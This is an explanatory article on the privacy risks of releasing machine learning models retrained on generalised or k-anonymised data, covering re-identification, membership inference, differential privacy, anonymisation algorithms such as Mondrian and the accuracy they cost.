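# Privacy risks of retraining machine learning models on anonymised or generalised data

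## How models are trained on generalised data, and what can leak

A machine learning model trained on records about people can reveal facts about them, even to someone who never sees the records. One precaution is to make the records less precise before training, for example by replacing exact ages with age ranges and full postcodes with districts, and by removing the rarest rows. Statisticians and computer scientists developed these techniques for publishing tables. Using them to prepare a model for release is more recent, and the protection they give a published table may not extend to a model trained on that table.

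For example, a hospital might have a model that predicts which patients will need readmission, and a software company might want to buy it. The hospital's table holds each patient's name, birth date, sex, postcode and diagnosis, and the hospital is uneasy about selling anything derived from it. So it deletes the names, makes the birth dates and postcodes less precise, trains a new model on the result, and offers the company that model instead.

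### From raw table to retrained model

The hospital started with a raw table and a model trained on it, and now also has a generalised table and a retrained model. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020) described this procedure at IBM in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models* and tried it on US census records and on 421,095 loans from the Lending Club platform. In their version, the original model's predictions guide the coarsening. They conclude that the retrained model can be "stored and shared freely", which is a legal claim as well as a technical one.

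Only the retrained model is meant to be released. The hospital keeps the raw table because it still needs it to treat patients, and it usually keeps the original model in storage too; retraining deletes neither. But if outside customers could already query the original model, withdrawing it does not erase the answers they collected. The generalised table can also stay in storage, unless the hospital pays for training in the cloud and has to send the table to the provider. Goldsteen and colleagues had such outsourced training partly in mind.

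Someone who buys a trained model receives a saved model file. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) examines what such a file contains. (A trusted research environment is a secure platform on which approved researchers analyse confidential data without taking it away.) The file holds the model's architecture, the parameters set by training, and often configuration details such as variable names. For a logistic regression, the parameters are roughly one weight per input column. A nearest-neighbour model's file must also contain the training examples, because the model predicts by looking up those most similar to the new case. A hospital that sells a nearest-neighbour model therefore also sells the generalised table it was trained on.

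Most models fall between these extremes, and nobody can tell what a model contains about a given patient by reading its file. Staff at research environments are used to checking graphs and tables by eye. Jefferson and colleagues interviewed 14 British and 6 international environments and found that none had a mature process for checking trained models. Smith, Preen and colleagues have since published open-source software for this, which assesses the training settings beforehand and runs simulated attacks on the finished model (*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, 2022).

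### Quasi-identifiers, generalisation and the 1/k bound

The columns of the hospital's table carry different risks. An identifier, such as a name or passport number, points to one person on its own, and the hospital deletes it first. A quasi-identifier does not identify anyone alone but may do so when combined with other attributes; the statistician Tore Dalenius introduced the term in 1986. The usual example is birth date, sex and postcode. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) cites an estimate that these three together single out 87 per cent of the US population. A confidential attribute is information the patient would want to keep private, here the diagnosis.

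Removing identifiers alone does not make data anonymous. The Group Insurance Commission, which bought health cover for Massachusetts state employees, believed that its medical data were anonymous, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars. The list gave every voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and gender. The medical data also included the last three, so anyone with both datasets could use those columns to join them.

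In 1998 Samarati and Sweeney reported in *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* that 12 per cent of the 54,805 people on the Cambridge list had a birth date that nobody else on it shared. Adding the five-digit ZIP code raised the figure to 69 per cent, and using the full postal code instead raised it to 97 per cent. The paper also proposed a remedy that later research has built on or disputed.

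Their worked example is a table of eleven patients with columns for ethnicity, birth date, sex, ZIP code and marital status. Generalisation means replacing a value with a coarser one. If the data holder reduces every birth date to its year, ten of the eleven rows fall into five matching pairs. The eleventh patient, a widow in ZIP code 02142, still matches nobody. Finding her a match by generalisation alone would mean making nearly every column coarser for every patient. In one of the two solutions, birth years become a multi-year band, ZIP codes lose their last digit, marital status records only whether the person has ever married, and ethnicity becomes "person". Suppression means deleting a value or a whole record that is too rare to hide by generalisation. Deleting the widow's row lets the other ten keep everything except the day and month of birth.

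The ten remaining rows are 2-anonymous. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. The rows that share a combination form a group.

The privacy guarantee follows by counting. Suppose an attacker knows that a certain patient is in the table and knows all of her quasi-identifiers. The attacker can find her group but has no means of telling its members apart, so the chance of picking her record is one divided by the size of the group. Writing u(r) for the number of records that look the same as record r, including r itself:

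risk(r) = 1/u(r) ≤ 1/k

*The Costs of Anonymization*, a 2024 case study with clinical data, calls this well-informed attacker the prosecutor and treats the risk for the most exposed record as the prosecutor's risk for the whole table. An attacker who does not know whether the patient is in the table is no more likely to succeed. *Statistical biases due to anonymization evaluated in an open clinical dataset* (2022) reports on a table of COVID-19 patients in which the highest risk was 100 per cent before anonymisation, because some records were unique. After anonymisation, each record matched at least ten others, and the highest risk fell to 1/11, or 9.09 per cent.

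The bound requires the data holder to have listed every column that an outsider could link to another source. Samarati and Sweeney concede that no data holder can be sure of this, since there are too many pharmacy records, membership lists and other half-public sources to survey. The bound also requires the table to hold at most one row per person. Otherwise, a hospital that keeps one row per admission could satisfy k = 5 with five rows from the same patient.

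Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez add two conditions for the 1/k limit to hold. First, the generalisation must not be reversible. An attacker who knows the rules can sometimes reverse it if the data holder generalises no more than strictly necessary. Second, the hospital must not release overlapping tables. If a patient appears in two releases and her groups differ, the attacker can narrow the candidates to the records common to both groups, which may be just one. They still consider the limit a good one because, when it holds, it is meaningful for any k above 1. They propose making the limit itself the definition, so that a reversible method would not qualify however many matching rows it produced.

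### Three kinds of disclosure

Re-identification is linking a record to the person it describes. In Samarati and Sweeney's example, the birth date, sex and ZIP code in a widow's record match one entry on a voter list, "Sue J. Carlson" of Main Street. The match reveals that she has reported shortness of breath.

Attribute disclosure means learning a confidential fact about someone, with or without finding their exact record. The 2-anonymous table includes two single men with birth year 1961 and ZIP code 02138, one with chest pain and the other with obesity. If both had chest pain, anyone who knew that such a man was in the table would learn his complaint without working out which row was his. The table would still be 2-anonymous, because plain k-anonymity places no condition on the confidential column. Researchers later devised extensions that add such a condition.

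Membership inference means using a model to work out whether a given person's record was in its training data. The software company might enter a neighbour's details into the readmission model, see an unusually confident prediction, and conclude that the neighbour has been a patient at that hospital. The 1/k bound limits how well an attacker can tell the members of a group apart. It does not limit membership inference, because an attacker does not need to tell them apart to find out whether the neighbour was in the table.

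One kind of inference belongs under none of these headings. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that has learned a strong correlation between people's visible traits and their genetic risk of a disease. Anyone can use the model to guess the risk of any person with those traits, including people who never shared their data. No treatment of the training table can prevent this without making the model useless. A person's risk from being in the table is whatever the model reveals about them beyond what it reveals about a similar person who is not in it.

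### Why membership shows, and when it matters

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training records. Some of the improvement comes from patterns that also hold for new cases, and the rest comes from overfitting, which means fitting the accidental details of those particular records. Overfitting makes the model more accurate, and usually more confident, on its training records than on others from the same population. An attacker who holds a person's record can therefore feed it to the model and use the response to judge whether the record was in the training data.

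Shokri and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in 2016 and at a conference in 2017, were the first to turn this into a general attack on models. One of their targets was a model that a Google service trained on 10,000 records of Texas hospital stays to predict each patient's main procedure from among the hundred most common. It was right on 66 per cent of its training records and 51 per cent of new ones. An attacker can exploit that gap by guessing "member" whenever the model gets a record right and "non-member" otherwise. Given equal numbers of each, the attacker will be correct about 66 per cent of the members and 49 per cent of the non-members, or 57.5 per cent overall, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Shokri and colleagues did better by training a second model, on imitations of the target, to recognise the pattern of confidence values typical of members. For half of the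 hundred procedures, more than 70 per cent of the records it flagged as members really were members, and for over twenty procedures the figure exceeded 85 per cent.

A 15-point gap is large. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) counts any model with a gap above 10 points as overfitted, and argues that a competent organisation would not deploy such a model. By that standard, the Texas result shows that the leak exists, but it is weak evidence of how much a well-built model leaks.

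Whether membership is worth hiding depends on the table. An attacker gains nothing by learning that someone appears in a national census. But learning that someone's record helped train a model for dosing a particular drug may reveal that they have the disease the drug treats. Even Jebreel and colleagues, who are sceptics, give HIV, cancer and addiction programmes as cases where presence alone is confidential. In such tables every row has the same confidential value, so an attacker who establishes membership also learns that value.

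Outside such cases, they regard membership inference as a weak threat. They argue that an attacker can infer a confidential fact from someone's membership with certainty only by knowing that no one else fits the same description, which requires a training table covering the whole population. But then everyone is a member, so there is nothing to infer. If the table covers only part of the population, the person can always say that the record belongs to someone else.

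I is hard to fault this as a point about certainty.

It has less force against an attacker who is content with a good guess, such as an insurer setting a premium. It also depends heavily on how much the attacker already knows. Someone who knows only an age and a district will find many people who fit. Shokri and colleagues assume an attacker who holds the complete record, and the Texas records had 6,170 yes-or-no features, so two people are unlikely to match by chance. But an attacker who already knows that much may have little left to learn.

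### Differential privacy

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the side of membership. It is a property of the procedure that turns data into an output, whereas k-anonymity is a property of a finished table. Let κ be a procedure with some randomness in it, for instance a training algorithm that adds noise as it learns. Let X₁ and X₂ be any two tables that differ in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, in every such case,

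Pr[κ(X₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[κ(X₂) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. It also limits what an attacker can learn about whether someone was in the training data. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient was in the data, and knows every other record in it. When ε is 1, the attacker can end up at most 73 per cent sure that the patient was included. When ε is 10, that limit rises to above 99.99 per cent.

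The inequality covers the whole record whatever the attacker knows, so no one has to guess which columns an outsider might link. Repeated releases are also easier to account for, because two procedures run on the same people with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy the definition with ε₁ + ε₂. The drawback is that the procedures must add noise, and a smaller ε requires more of it. Ordinary generalisation involves no randomness, so a table coarsened by fixed rules does not satisfy the inequality for any finite ε, however large its k, unless the rules ignore the data.

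Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez object that practitioners often regain accuracy by raising ε, sometimes beyond 50, and still call the result differentially private. The inventors of the definition had values up to about 1 in mind. NIST, the US standards institute, describes differential privacy as relatively mature and already in use at large technology companies and the Census Bureau, but says it lacks common standards, which makes it hard for buyers to judge what a vendor is promising. To address this, NIST finalised *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025.

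## Choosing the quasi-identifiers and generalising the table

Before the hospital generalises its table, it has to guess which columns an outsider could already know about a patient. Differential privacy does not require this guess. No later step can correct a wrong guess, however large k is.

### Which columns an outsider could know

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used summary tables from the 1990 census to estimate that 87 per cent of Americans (216 million of 248 million) probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full birth date. The share fell to 53 per cent when she replaced the ZIP code with the town, and to 18 per cent with the county.

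The Cambridge voter list shows why the numbers are so high. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, but the list had only 54,805 voters. The hospital also cannot judge rarity one column at a time. One of Sweeney's example tables has twelve people, including six white people and five women, but only one white woman.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000. He could not fully explain the gap, because he lacked details of the earlier method. He suspected the 1990 data: nobody could look up the full count by ZIP code, and the sample that did allow it lumped ages into five-year bands. His own method is easy to check. The census gives the number of people of each sex and age in each ZIP code, and he assumed that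 births fall evenly over the year. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and a year of birth, the chance that a given one of them has a birthday to herself is

(364/365)^(n−1)

For 200 women of the same age in one ZIP code, that comes to about 58 per cent. Golle's figure is better documented than the 87 per cent figure, which there is little reason to keep quoting. The hospital's position hardly changes, though, because a table in which six in ten patients are unique is not anonymous either.

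Golle's results for coarser birth dates are more useful to the hospital. With sex and ZIP code unchanged, 4.2 per cent of the population is unique when the birth date is reduced to year and month, and 0.2 per cent when it is reduced to year. With only the year, nine in ten people under 50 share their values with at least 39 others. Protection weakens after 50 because there are fewer people of each age. It also depends on the size of the area. Cohen (2022) cites a figure of 44 per cent unique in the 2010 census on age, sex and census block, which is far smaller than a ZIP code.

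Most tables have more than three columns. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, fitted a statistical model to a 5 per cent census sample from Massachusetts. The model estimates p(x), the probability that a random resident has a particular combination of values x. In a population of n people, the chance that someone with those values is the only one is

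ξ(x) = (1 − p(x))^(n−1)

"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" estimates that 99.98 per cent of Massachusetts residents would be unique on 15 demographic attributes. It also examines the case of William Weld, the governor whose medical record Sweeney had found from his ZIP code, birth date and sex. Weld had a 58 per cent chance of being unique on those three attributes. The chance that the match was correct was higher, at 77 per cent, because an attacker who finds two candidates will still pick the right one half the time. If the record had also listed his five children, the match would have been 99.8 per cent certain.

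Several people have objected to figures of this kind. One critic, in a reply published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, faulted an earlier study of credit-card records for counting people who were unique in a sample. The critic simulated 22 million people, drew a 5 per cent sample, and showed that 90 per cent of the sample could be unique when under 1 per cent of the population was. This objection does not apply to the 99.98 per cent figure, which is an estimate for the whole population. It does apply to a hospital that counts the unique rows in its own table and treats the result as the share of patients a stranger could find. But it does not apply if an attacker already knows that the patient is in the table, because being unique in the table is then enough to identify them.

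A unique record cannot always be linked to a name, either. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports a test that Sweeney's team ran on volunteers who had shared their DNA with the Personal Genome Project. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the team named 241 of these (42 per cent) using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97 per cent of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct. The 42 per cent success rate is well below even Golle's 63 per cent, presumably because the public records were incomplete.

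In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at data anonymisation and privacy* (2019), the pharmacoepidemiologist Stephen Evans wrote that British medical research databases withhold exact birth dates and postcodes, and that only bona fide researchers can use them. Withholding those details is consistent with Golle's point that coarsening the right columns helps a great deal. The restriction on access does not help a hospital that means to sell its model, because the buyer works outside any such controlled setting.

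The risk of identification also depends on how many people an attacker has to search through. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) measure the success of an attack as the average, over everyone in the population, of one divided by the number of people who share that person's values, and model how this average falls as the population grows. They forecast that a technique that identifies 99 per cent of people among 100 and 80 per cent among 1,000 would identify about 21 per cent among 10,000. Their forecasts for populations ten times larger than those they had measured were typically off by about 5 percentage points. A hospital can therefore test a candidate set of columns on a small sample and use the model to estimate the risk in a whole city.

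### Why each extra column is expensive

Some data holders work from a fixed list, such as Safe Harbor in the US health privacy rules, which names the identifiers to remove. *A privacy-preserving design for sharing demand-driven patient datasets over permissioned blockchains* reports the objection that this list includes only two quasi-identifiers, dates and city, and misses others such as gender and occupation. Senavirathne and Torra write in *Systematic Evaluation of Probabilistic k-Anonymity for Privacy Preserving Micro-data Publishing and Analysis* that, more often, experts who know the data choose the quasi-identifiers. In their experiments, they used the anonymisation software ARX to find a subset of columns that together picked out more than 99 per cent of the records. For comparison, they also treated every column as a quasi-identifier except the one the model had to predict.

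A confidential column can be a quasi-identifier too. In an example by Rocher and colleagues, a man has told people at work that he has breast cancer. His employer uses the diagnosis, along with his birth date and ZIP code, to find his row in an insurer's table, and learns from it that his latest treatment has failed. By this logic, the hospital's diagnosis column also belongs on the list of quasi-identifiers, although it is the column the hospital most wants to keep exact.

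A column left off the list of quasi-identifiers stays exact in every row, and if an outsider knows it, the 1/k bound no longer holds. But each column on the list adds a value that all members of a group must share. If the hospital has 50,000 patients and chooses k = 5, the table can contain at most 10,000 groups, and fourteen yes-or-no columns already make 16,384 combinations. Real patients are not spread evenly over the combinations, so some groups will have fewer than five members with far fewer columns than that.

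This is why the damage is greatest in wide tables. The Texas hospital records that Shokri and colleagues attacked had 6,170 yes-or-no features, and no useful grouping of them is conceivable. Leaving most of them off the list is hard to justify, because an outsider who knows four or five of a patient's procedures could use them to find the patient's row, and the hospital cannot predict which ones the outsider will know. Senavirathne and Torra cite a 2005 result by Aggarwal that, with many quasi-identifiers, k-anonymity forces the data holder to suppress most of the values. In their own tests on six public datasets, enlarging the list damaged the data more than raising k did. They measured the damage as lost statistical dependence between columns, using a method that swaps values instead of coarsening them, so the finding is only indirect evidence about generalisation. They advise using few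 quasi-identifiers, but that leaves more columns unprotected against an attacker.

A cruder option is to delete every column that is neither a quasi-identifier nor the value to predict. Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues (2021) did this in *k-Anonymity in Practice* to keep their comparison of four anonymisation algorithms on four real datasets clean. A hospital that did the same would leave no column exact by oversight, but its model would lose any predictive information in the deleted columns.

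### Coarser values and what they cost

Once the list is fixed, the hospital decides which broader values may replace each exact value. For categories and codes it draws up a generalisation hierarchy, a tree with the exact values at the bottom and broader ones above. In an example by Slijepčević and colleagues, the postcodes 3500 and 3506 both become 350\*, while 3104 and 3105 become 310\*. The top of the tree is \*\*\*\*, which gives no information. For numbers such as age, the hospital can draw up a hierarchy of bands or let an algorithm find the ranges.

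To compare one coarsened table with another it also needs a measure of what each has lost. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *Utility-Based Anonymization for Privacy Preservation with Less Information Loss*, proposed the normalised certainty penalty. If a range from y to z replaces a number in column A, the penalty for that value is

NCP = (z − y) / (max A − min A)

where the maximum and minimum come from the original table. An exact value has a penalty of 0, and a range as wide as the whole column has a penalty of 1. For a category, the penalty is the number of bottom-level values under the new, broader value, divided by the number of distinct values in the column. Turning 3500 into 350\* therefore costs 2/4, or 0.5. The penalty for a whole table is the sum over all records and columns, and the hospital can give a column extra weight if it matters more for the analysis. Xu and colleagues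 suggest that age will often deserve more weight than location in the study of a disease.

Xu and colleagues devised the penalty because older measures depended only on group sizes. The discernibility metric, for instance, adds up the squares of the group sizes, so smaller groups always score better. In Xu and colleagues' example, a data holder could arrange six records as three pairs, scoring 12, or as two groups of three, scoring 18. But one of the pairs joins two records that are far apart, and the widths of all the ranges add up to 190 for the pairs and 150 for the groups of three. The groups of three are both more private and more precise, despite their worse score.

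The hospital can apply a coarsening rule globally or locally. Under global recoding, records with the same original values always get the same coarse values. The least flexible form, full-domain generalisation, moves a whole column up to one level of its hierarchy, so every postcode loses its last digit or none does. Multidimensional recoding is more flexible, because the range that replaces an age can depend on the other columns. LeFevre, DeWitt and Ramakrishnan illustrate this in *Mondrian Multidimensional K-Anonymity* with six patients aged 25 to 28. Recoding age on its own turns all six ages into 25–28. Recoding it together with sex and ZIP code gives the ranges 25–26, 25–27 and 27–28, and the table is still 2-anonymous.

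Local recoding can also put two identical records in different groups. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with six people, two of whom are 30 years old and live in ZIP code 53711. Their global solution for k = 3 keeps these two together and produces the age ranges 25–30 and 24–32. Their local solution separates them, which narrows the age ranges to 24–30 and 30–32. They present this as a case where local recoding can lose less information, but under their own penalty the result depends on how the columns are weighted. The local version has wider ZIP code ranges, and if both columns count equally, its mean penalty per person is 1.25, against 1.06 for the global version. The local version has the lower penalty only if age counts for more than 1.6 times as much as ZIP code. On larger tables, both real and synthetic, their local methods did do better than the global method they compared them with.

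Suppressing a single cell is the same as moving its value to the top of its hierarchy. The patient stays in the table, but with a gap that the hospital will usually have to fill with an estimate before training. Senavirathne and Torra warn that this can further reduce accuracy. Suppressing the whole record avoids the gap but removes that patient from the training data.

### Mondrian, and eight people to try it on

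LeFevre and colleagues named their algorithm after the painter Piet Mondrian because it cuts the data into rectangles. It begins with all the records in one group and then proceeds as follows.

1. Choose the quasi-identifier with the widest range of values in the group, relative to its range in the whole table.
2. Find the median of that column and cut there, provided that at least k records remain on each side. If they do not, try another column.
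3. Repeat with each of the two halves.
4. When no group allows another cut, replace the values in each group with a summary, such as their range or their mean.

Suppose a table contains eight people aged 31, 32, 34, 36, 41, 43, 45 and 58, with age as the only quasi-identifier and k = 3. Their ages span 27 years. Cutting at the median, between 36 and 41, leaves four people on each side. Neither half can be cut again, because four people cannot form two groups of at least three. The younger group's ages are generalised to 31–36, a width of 5 years, and the older group's to 41–58, a width of 17.

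The 58-year-old's record accounts for most of that second width. Suppose the hospital first suppresses it, counting it as a total loss with a penalty of 1, and then makes the same cut.

| Version | Ranges | Sum of penalties | Mean over eight people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 31–58 | 8 × 27/27 = 8.00 | 1.00 |
| One median cut | 31–36 and 41–58 | 4 × 5/27 + 4 × 17/27 = 3.26 | 0.41 |
| 58-year-old suppressed, then one cut | 31–36 and 41–45 | 4 × 5/27 + 3 × 4/27 + 1 = 2.19 | 0.27 |

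Suppressing the record lowers the mean penalty for the other seven people from 0.38 to 0.17, so by this measure the hospital should delete it. But the training data then includes no one over 45. Every deleted record carries a penalty of 1, so losing a 36-year-old with close neighbours on both sides counts as much as losing the only older patient in the table. Golle's figures suggest that the same problem would arise in other tables, because people over 50 are easier to single out. A procedure that deletes the records that are hardest to hide will tend to delete theirs, and these may be the patients who matter most for a model that predicts readmission.

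Here the median happens to be the best place to cut. Cutting after the third person would give a mean penalty of 0.55, and after the fifth, 0.44. In general, Mondrian doesn't guarantee the best cuts, because it chooses them one at a time and never revises them. Finding the best possible set of cuts is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every table. But Mondrian is fast, with a running time that grows roughly as n log n for n records.

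LeFevre and colleagues also worked out how large its groups can get. With d quasi-identifiers, and at most m records that are identical on all of them, a group that allows no further cut holds at most

2d(k − 1) + m

records. To reach the limit, imagine one record in the middle and k − 1 others on either side of it along every column. Any cut then strands fewer than k records on one side. With k = 5 and no duplicates, the limit is 9 records for one quasi-identifier and 81 for ten. That is a worst case, but it is the same trouble with wide tables in another form: the hospital asks for groups of five and may get groups many times larger. A relaxed version of the algorithm, which recodes locally by dividing records that fall exactly on the median between the two sides, keeps every group below 2k.

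### Other ways to form the groups

El Emam and colleagues published Optimal Lattice Anonymization in 2009. It uses full-domain generalisation, so it depends on the hierarchies. Slijepčević and colleagues describe how it works. Suppose the hospital allows four levels for birth date (day, month, year, decade), three for postcode, and two for sex (kept or removed). The table then has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible versions, which the algorithm arranges in a lattice with the exact table at the bottom and the coarsest at the top. It tests a version halfway up. The version passes if the records that must be suppressed because their groups are too small make up no more than a set share of the table, for example 3 per cent.

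*Utility-preserving anonymization for health data publishing* explains that if a version is k-anonymous, so is every coarser version above it, and if it is not, neither is any finer version below it. After each test, the algorithm therefore marks every version whose result is now known and moves on to the half that is still undecided. Finally, it takes the least coarse version that passed on each path through the lattice and keeps the one that scores lowest on a measure of information loss.

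"Optimal" here means the best of the versions that the hospital's hierarchies allow, by its chosen measure. A different hierarchy or measure can give a quite different table. Slijepčević and colleagues found that even a small change in k could move the algorithm's solution to another part of the lattice and abruptly change the accuracy of the models they trained. The lattice also grows quickly, with ten columns of four levels each producing more than a million versions. In *Efficient and effective pruning strategies for health data de-identification*, Prasser, Kohlmayer and Kuhn (2016) attribute the poor performance of earlier search methods on many attributes to this exponential growth.

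The top-down greedy method of Xu and colleagues splits the records into two groups, then splits each group in the same way, without using a lattice. To choose a split, it starts from a random record, finds the record with the largest certainty penalty when grouped with it, and repeats from there until the penalty stops growing much. The last two records become the seeds of the new groups, and every other record joins the group where it adds the smaller penalty. Among the eight people, the seeds are the 31-year-old and the 58-year-old, and only the 45-year-old joins the 58-year-old in the first split. That group of two is too small for k = 3. The method repairs such groups at the end, either by moving in records from a large group or by merging with a neighbouring group, whichever adds the smaller penalty.

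Clustering methods instead build groups from individual records. The version that Slijepčević and colleagues tested picks a record at random, groups it with its k − 1 nearest neighbours, and repeats this with the remaining records. If fewer than k records are left at the end, they join the nearest group. The result depends on which records are picked. If the first pick is the 43-year-old, the 41- and 45-year-olds join her group. If the next is the 58-year-old, the nearest people still available are 36 and 34, so the group covers 24 of the 27 years.

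Microaggregation forms similar groups but replaces the values in each group with their average instead of a range. The usual algorithm, MDAV, finds an extreme record, groups it with its k − 1 nearest neighbours, and repeats this until fewer than 2k records remain. Starting from 58, it would group 43, 45 and 58, with an average of 48.7, and the other five people would share an average of 34.8. Microaggregation works well for ages and incomes but poorly for occupations, which have no average.

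The top-down greedy method can take some account of what the model is for, because the hospital can weight the columns in the certainty penalty, but the hospital has to choose those weights itself. With equal weights, the method would coarsen the table in the same way for a model of readmission as for a model of hospital costs. So would Mondrian when it simply cuts the column with the widest range. (Goldsteen and colleagues instead use a decision tree, fitted to the original model's predictions, to choose where to cut.)

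### Turning ranges into numbers, and new patients into ranges

Most training algorithms need numbers, so a range such as "41–58" must be converted to a single value. The simplest choice is the midpoint, which turns the two ranges from the median cut into 33.5 and 49.5. Using each group's mean instead gives 33.25 and 46.75. The mean is closer to most of the actual ages in the older group, where three of the four people are 45 or younger. Slijepčević and colleagues used the mean value of each range. The hospital could also use one member's actual age, for example 45, to represent the whole group. In each case everyone in the group gets the same number, so the table remains k-anonymous.

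The hospital could also label the groups with the codes 1 and 2, but a linear model would then treat every step from one group to the next as the same size, however far apart the ages are. One-hot encoding, the common practice for categories such as occupation, gives each category its own column, which holds 1 for the people in that category and 0 for everyone else. The same method works for ranges. The model then makes no assumption about the distance between ranges, but it loses the information that 41–58 is older than 31–36.

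Once the model is in use, new patients arrive with exact ages. Senavirathne and Torra point out that a model trained on generalised categories cannot process values that were absent from its training data, so the owner has to add a conversion step before the model. With one-hot columns the problem is obvious because there is no column for "41", but midpoints can hide it. A decision tree trained on the values 33.5 and 49.5 would normally split halfway between them, at 41.5. If the hospital enters a new patient's exact age of 41, the tree sends her to the younger branch without an error message, although the 41-year-old in the training table was in the older group.

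So the hospital has to convert each new patient's data by the same rule it applied to the table, and it has to keep that rule, not just the labels. Someone aged 38 falls outside the ranges 31–36 and 41–58, but the cut at 36 puts everyone over that age in the older group. Local recoding may not produce such a rule. In the example by Xu and colleagues, a new 30-year-old from ZIP code 53711 could belong to either group, because the recoding put one person with exactly those values in each. This hardly matters for a published table, which nobody will add to, but it is a drawback for a model.

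Conversion cannot make up for missing data. If the hospital deleted the 58-year-old's record, the older group would be 41–45, and the rule would assign a new 70-year-old patient to it, giving her the prediction for someone in their early forties. Without conversion, a linear model would extend the line through its two training values far beyond the higher one, and the data would support that prediction no better.

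Accuracy tests can miss all this. Slijepčević and colleagues generalised each dataset before dividing it into training and test records, so their models never received exact values. Their results apply to a hospital that generalises every new patient's record correctly. If the hospital sells the model, the buyer also needs the rule for generalising records, and publishing that rule can sometimes help an attacker reverse the generalisation.

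Senavirathne and Torra's method avoids the conversion. It groups similar records and shuffles the exact values among the members of each group, so 41, 43, 45 and 58 all stay in the table but may end up in the wrong rows. A model trained on this table accepts exact ages, and it can still learn from the 58. However, a row may no longer describe any real patient, and shuffling weakens the relationships between columns that the model is supposed to learn.

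## How much accuracy the model loses

Coarsening the hospital's table removes detail that the model could have used, so the retrained model will usually predict less accurately than the original. Published measurements of this loss range from almost nothing to complete failure, in large part because the experiments coarsened different columns and compared their results with different baselines.

The loss is easiest to see when the model's only inputs are quasi-identifiers. Take the eight people from the Mondrian example, and suppose that the 32-, 43-, 45- and 58-year-olds were later readmitted. After the median cut, a model that uses only age must give everyone in a group the same prediction. The best it can do is predict the more common outcome in each group, which is right for three of the four younger people and three of the four older ones, or 75 per cent. Without the cut it would be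 right for 50 per cent. In general, if n(g, c) is the number of people in group g with outcome c, and the table holds n people, the highest accuracy such a model can reach on the table is

(1/n) × Σ_g max_c n(g, c)

The loss of accuracy therefore depends on whether the people in a group had the same outcome. Placing a hundred patients in one group loses no accuracy if all of them were readmitted, but if only two patients in a group of four were readmitted, the model can do no better than chance at predicting which two.

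### Four algorithms on four datasets

Slijepčević and colleagues ran Mondrian, Optimal Lattice Anonymization, the top-down greedy method and nearest-neighbour clustering with k from 2 to 100. They trained four classifiers on each anonymised table: a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary; a nearest-neighbour classifier; a random forest, which combines many independent decision trees; and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

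Their main measure is the F1 score. Precision is the share of the cases a model flags that are real, recall is the share of real cases that it flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Dataset | Records | Quasi-identifiers | What the model predicts | Loss in F1 for k up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (1994 US census) | 45,222 | 8 | Income above $50,000 | Almost none |
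| Contraceptive choice (Indonesia, 1987) | 1,473 | 3 | No method, short-term or long-term | About 7% |
| California housing | 20,640 | 5 | Position relative to the ocean | About 13% |
| Mammographic masses | 830 | 5 | Benign or malignant | About 13% |

These figures are the study's own summary, and they seem to describe the better combinations of algorithm and classifier. The Adult figure is for a random forest on data anonymised with Mondrian. On the mammography data, the loss with Mondrian and the lattice method was between 18 and 58 per cent from k = 59 upwards, depending on the classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier did no better than a rule that always predicts the most common class.

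Accuracy fell suddenly at k = 59. At k = 58, Mondrian produced five groups, each containing mostly masses of the same kind. At k = 59, it produced seven groups with narrower age ranges but discarded the shape of the mass. At k = 62, it produced only three groups, which differed only in age. 830 records can form at most 14 groups of 59, so one unlucky cut matters a great deal. The housing data showed a similar fall of up to 17 per cent at k = 79, when latitude disappeared from every group.

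Adult is larger, and its 45,222 records can form 452 groups of 100. The lattice method still failed on it at k = 85, where it removed marital status, the column most strongly correlated with income, from every record. XGBoost then did no better than always predicting the more common income class. Mondrian matched or beat the lattice method in most of the experiments. Its results were also the steadiest, probably because it does not have to coarsen a whole column at once.

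The greedy and clustering methods also performed well on Adult, but on other datasets their scores fluctuated as k changed. The fluctuations persisted when Slijepčević and colleagues, who first suspected the random choice of starting records, fixed the random seed. This is because raising k by one puts an extra record in the first group, so every later group starts from a different place.

In tests on the Adult dataset, the lattice method could suppress (delete) up to 0, 3, 6 or 9 per cent of the records, and no limit was clearly best. Deleting more records let the algorithm keep a finer version of the table up to a higher k. Between k = 62 and k = 84, for example, it deleted more and more records while F1 stayed level. With suppression, the scores fluctuated more, but the individual drops were smaller on average.

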